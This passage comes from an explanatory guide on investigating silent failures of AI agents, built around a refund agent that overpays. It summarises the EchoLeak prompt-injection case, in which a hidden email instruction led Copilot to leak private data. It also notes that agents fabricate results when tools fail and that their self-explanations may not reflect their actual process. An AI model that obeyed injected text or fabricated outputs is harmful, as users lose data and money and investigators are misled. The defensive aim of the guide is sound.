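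| Amplifier | The order tool dropped decimal points, and the payment tool accepted any amount up to the order total | Correct the order tool, and reject refunds above the price paid |
| Concealer | The dashboard counted errors, and nobody compared refunds with prices | Run the ledger comparison every hour |

Wu calls a repair that addresses only the trigger "cosmetic". Malformed characters and odd prices will always keep arriving from outside, but a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers, and its owner controls them. If the shop only restored the old price format, the next supplier to send a price with a decimal point would cause the failure again.

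According to Wu, every failure that recurred had received a repair that fixed only its immediate trigger. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is easy to call a repair superficial once the failure has returned. In a more concrete example, the developers added a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same omission in eight others. The study recorded no repeats of failures whose lessons the developers had turned into automatic scans of the whole code base, but it lasted only eight weeks.

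The three layers are useful even when the model did misread the message, as when the agent refunds a toaster instead of a kettle. The trigger may be a customer's message that says "it arrived broken" about an order with two items. The amplifier would be a procedure that lets the agent guess which item the customer means, and the concealer would be a review sample with few such orders.

### What an investigator needs to know

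Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give a longer list of places to look, drawing on methods from fields such as aviation. They separate three kinds of factor:

- *System factors* are the same in every run. They include the model's training, its standing instructions and the code that connects it to tools.
- *Contextual factors* depend on the task, such as a vague request, an unavailable tool or a false web page.
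- *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

One of their short examples is a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history. When the order service limits the agent's requests, the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone who read only the reply might blame the model, but the tool log would show the refused lookup.

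A coding agent that adds Stripe payments to a website could also make any of the four cognitive errors. It might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate, misunderstand subscriptions and never bill customers a second time, choose to build its own card form when a safer one exists, or write otherwise correct code without error handling. The toaster refund also has more than one possible cause. The agent may have missed the word "kettle", or understood it and then sent the wrong product code. The customer gets the same wrong refund either way, but better instructions would help only if the agent had missed the word.

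Ezell and colleagues present one full case, EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent disclose private data. The surrounding software failed to filter the email (a system factor), and the attacker could place text in the inbox (a contextual factor). The public advisories contain no logs, so Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or identified it as hostile and followed it anyway. Without the run record, someone investigating a wrong refund would face the same problem, even if no attack was involved.

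They therefore recommend what to put in an incident report and what developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) should keep in case an investigator asks:

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times |
| The system | Exact version, settings such as the random seed, links to public documentation | Training and evaluation documents, and a log of changes for each version |
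| Tools | Name, version, abilities and access requirements | Each call and response, the tool's state before and after, and how the agent got access |

The paper also proposes giving investigators secure access to the model itself after serious incidents. Much of this could fail if the supplier deletes its logs too soon. The paper cites Anthropic's 2025 policy, which was to keep business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. A wrong refund doesn't violate those policies, so a shop that relied on its supplier's logs could find them deleted after 30 days.

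The report should also include the silence time and who noticed the failure, both of which Wu wants recorded. For the kettle refunds, the silence time was nine days and an accounts clerk noticed the failure, so a reader can see that no automatic check worked.

### When the same input gives different results

Suppose an investigator reruns the toaster request and the agent correctly refunds the kettle. This proves little, because an agent that misreads such a message one time in ten would still handle a single rerun correctly 90% of the time.

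*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows how common this is, using a simulated back office for an online retailer where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Of 792 first attempts at tasks, 124 ended in a clear failure. The agents then tried those tasks twice more, and only 78 of the failures counted as systematic, meaning that at least two of the three attempts failed. By that rule, the agents succeeded on both repeats of the other 46.

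With an agent like this, a cause is something that raises the probability of failure. The investigator has to run the request many times both with and without the suspected cause. Suppose 40 runs of the original message produce 12 toaster refunds, and 40 runs with "it" changed to "the kettle" produce one. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the wording is probably a cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) automates this approach by resampling one step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts, though it was validated only on synthetic cases.

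Reading the records of failed runs can't replace such an experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that a reader can't tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They examined a safety benchmark in which harmful instructions reach agents by different routes. The benchmark's designers had put the instructions in responses from online services in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. That route accounted for 84.9% of successful attacks, which is about what one would expect if the route made no difference.

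They propose restoring the run to a point before the failure, changing one thing in the history the agent sees, and letting the run continue. The investigator could replace the price of 480 with 48, or insert 480 into a run that had gone well.

A restored run can differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and used a fixed script instead of a model. Copies restored from the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did. The saved state lacked the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched the original.

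An investigator should therefore first replay a run unchanged and compare it with the original, rather than compare two copies. The differences never altered the final score in this experiment, so their practical importance is uncertain. Exact replay may be impossible when another company hosts the model, and the investigator can then only compare failure rates.

The agent's own explanation of why it chose the toaster may not be reliable. The explanation will probably be fluent, but the agent can compose it from the run record, as any reader could. Ezell and colleagues note that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts may not match the process that produced the action.

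*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap in seven small open models. A simple classifier that read one model's internal activity identified the failing step in 48% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, but the result shows that a model's answer can leave out information the model contains.

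The agent's explanation can still suggest an experiment. If the agent writes that it chose the toaster because the toaster was the first item in the order, the investigator can list the items in reverse and run the request again.

### How well models locate the failing step

Reading every step of a failed run takes time, so several teams have tested whether a model can find the step that went wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested models on records of failed runs in which people had already marked the earliest decisive mistake. Five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, named the exact step in 43–52% of short runs (nine steps on average) and 25–39% of long runs (29 steps on average). These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs, which are too small to rank the models reliably.

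*FALAT* (2026) uses a dedicated search method and reports 46.0% on short runs and 29.1% on long ones. It adds that narrowing a failure to a range of steps is often enough. That is probably true of refund runs, which have only a few steps.

People can disagree about which step to mark. In the kettle run, one person might mark the lookup that returned 480 and another might mark the payment. Always naming the last step can also score well. Canale and Soulis cite Naagarajan and Streif's finding that this trick was right 67–96% of the time on existing test suites.

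In *ReplayRCA*, a model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It does the same with the agent's original action as a placebo, then subtracts:

repair score = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points on 62 systematic failures, and there were five that no model could repair. None of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Canale and Soulis also warn that correcting a step can rescue a run even if that step was not the earliest cause of the failure. For example, changing the payment from $480 to $48 would rescue a run, but the order tool would still be broken.

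In these tests the models had the information that the run had failed, which nobody has when a failure is silent. The researchers therefore had five models watch runs as they happened, without access to the outcome, and intervene at most once. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the best at explaining failures afterwards but the worst at preventing them. A model that writes good post-mortems therefore won't necessarily make a good monitor for the shop.

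### Why a list of checks catches old failures

Once the shop knows the cause, it will want a check that prevents a repeat. To test how well such checks work, Wu reviewed the assistant's first 15 incidents. For each one, Wu asked whether the existing checks could have caught it, why they hadn't, and whether the checks added afterwards would block the same kind of failure.

| Result | Incidents (of 15) |
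|---|---|
| Existing checks would have fully prevented it | 0 |
| Existing checks gave a partial early warning | 2 |
| The checks covered nothing of this kind | 12 |
| Later checks block at least half of this kind of failure | 13 |

Wu concludes that checks stop known failures from returning but don't predict new ones. Running the old checks more often would have made little difference to the 12 incidents in a category nobody had thought of.

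The figure of 13 is the weaker result because the two operators, Wu and Claude, scored checks they had written themselves, and they counted a check even if it blocked only half of the failure class. A sceptical outsider might well give the later checks a lower score. The zero, like the poor result for unit tests, partly reflects how Wu selected the incidents.

A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), had a similar result. It describes software that checks the assistant's output for signs of fabrication, such as error codes in a news digest. The software's fixed rules caught all six known cases and raised no false alarms on four good outputs, but they missed all four invented cases of a new kind, such as a false claim that a conference had accepted a paper. In 16 of 24 past incidents, the failure left no sign in the output for such software to detect.

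The refund shop should add a check after each incident and expect that check to catch the same failure when it returns. It shouldn't treat many passed checks as evidence that nothing else is wrong. To find new failures, people need to read run records, look at the output as customers would, and search for weak points in the checks. Wu suggests asking what each check would report if the thing it verifies had already failed.

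### Breaking a check on purpose

Sixty-seven of the assistant's checks reported a pass without testing anything. The program that ran the checks looked for each one's code in one field, but the code for these 67 was in a field with another name. The program therefore ran an empty piece of code, received no error and recorded a pass. The fault went unnoticed for months, until Wu deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and the check still passed.

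The shop's monthly test of its ledger comparison can follow the same method:

1. Run the comparison on a copy of the ledger and confirm that it passes.
2. Add a $480 refund for a $48 kettle.
3. Run the comparison again, with the same account and settings as the live version. It should fail and name the order.
4. Switch the price rule off and run it once more. The bad refund should now get through.
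5. Switch the rule back on, remove the refund and confirm that the comparison passes again.

Step 4 shows whether this rule or another one caught the fault. Wu switched off the detector for each of the six known cases in turn, and each case then went undetected.

A check can also stop working without anyone breaking a rule. One of the assistant's programs for verifying an audit log still returned "ok" after someone had deleted the whole log. A scan for leaked passwords reported "no leaks" even when it couldn't run. The shop should also try the comparison with the ledger missing and with its access withdrawn, and accept only "could not run" as the result.

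One of the assistant's alerts searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written, but its unit test passed because the test supplied the phrase. The shop can avoid this by copying test cases from real run records.

Another repair passed 22 tests but didn't fix the user's problem. The assistant's nightly summary drew nearly all its sources from a single month because it always read from the same end of an archive. The first repair made it read from the other end. Every test confirmed that the new mechanism worked, but none checked which months appeared in the summary. For the same reason, a test of the order tool should end by checking the amount that reaches the customer's card.

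### A drill for the refund agent

The shop can run a drill to find out whether warnings reach anyone, which testing checks one at a time doesn't show. Over ten working days, it plants 60 silent faults, six a day, without telling reviewers or the person on call. Staff place the orders through dummy accounts and receive the refunds on cards the shop owns, so no customer loses money.

| Fault, ten of each | What should catch it |
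|---|---|
| The order tool returns ten times the price | The price check before payment |
| The payment tool reports success but sends nothing | The ledger check before the message |
| The search for earlier refunds wrongly returns nothing | The check for an earlier refund |
| The agent pays without a photo | The rule on required steps |
| The agent refunds a toaster after a complaint about a kettle | A reviewer |
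| A fault devised by someone who hasn't seen the checks | Unknown |

The tool adapters can produce the first three faults on the chosen orders. Nobody can make an agent misread a message on demand, so a script replaces the agent for the fourth and fifth.

The shop also needs dummy orders without faults, so that reviewers can't treat every dummy account as suspect. With 300 of these, it can estimate how often a check raises false alarms. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* estimates this rate as 1/(*n* + 2) for a check that has raised no alarms on *n* good examples. A check that raises none on all 300 orders has an estimated rate of 0.33%, or about 33 false alarms a day on the shop's good refunds.

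Before the drill starts, the head of refunds should write down what counts as a pass. Wu did this for the software that reads the assistant's output. The software raised no alerts during its 12 recorded days of live operation, and the rules Wu had written beforehand required reporting its precision as undefined rather than perfect. The shop can calculate recall in the drill because it knows how many faults it planted.

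**Recall.** The shop should first confirm that each fault took effect. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* set up 2,100 runs with a fault, and in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have activated it. If 56 of the shop's 60 faults take effect and staff or software catch 42, recall is 75%, and the true figure for this mix is probably between 62% and 85%. The results for each kind of fault are more useful than the total, since the 14 misses might include all ten toaster refunds. But ten faults is a small sample, so even if the shop catches all ten, the true recall for that kind could be as low as 74%.

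The toaster refunds need separate treatment because reviewers read so few runs. They read 30 of the about 500 orders a day that contain several items, plus 50 runs from the whole day, so they would probably see at most one of the ten planted refunds. The organiser should therefore put all ten into the review queue to test whether reviewers recognise the mistake. The shop can work out separately how often such a run would reach the queue.

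**Silence time** starts when the wrong payment or message goes out, and an unread alert doesn't end it. A fault that a check stops before payment has no silence time. To time the later checks, the organiser can switch off the early ones for half of the dummy orders. Faults that nobody finds should be recorded as "still unnoticed at the end", because leaving them out would make the shop look faster at noticing faults than it is.

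Testing whether an incident reaches the right person needs a day of its own, because six faults a day won't bring the shop to its ceiling of 50 wrong refunds. On a Friday afternoon, the organiser lets 40 wrong amounts on dummy orders past the early checks, which brings the day's count to 60 with the usual 20 errors. This is a level 3 incident, so the head of refunds and the finance duty manager must hear of it within an hour. The head of refunds knows about the drill but not the date. The organiser notes when the first call came, who answered, which level the person on call chose and when each manager heard.

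If the person on call decides to withdraw the payment tool, which would delay real refunds, the organiser should reveal the drill and have them complete the step on a test system. If a real incident begins, the organiser ends the drill and hands over the list of dummy orders.

The shop also has to remove the dummy orders from its sales figures, error counts and any data it uses to train a classifier. Wu's automated tests wrote about three invented failures a day into the live records for roughly two months, and those records also held the evidence on whether the new software worked.

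The last row of the table probably matters most, because the shop's staff wrote the checks with the other five faults in mind. Each fault from that row that the checks miss should lead to a new check. That fault will be known by the next drill, so someone else should devise ten new ones.
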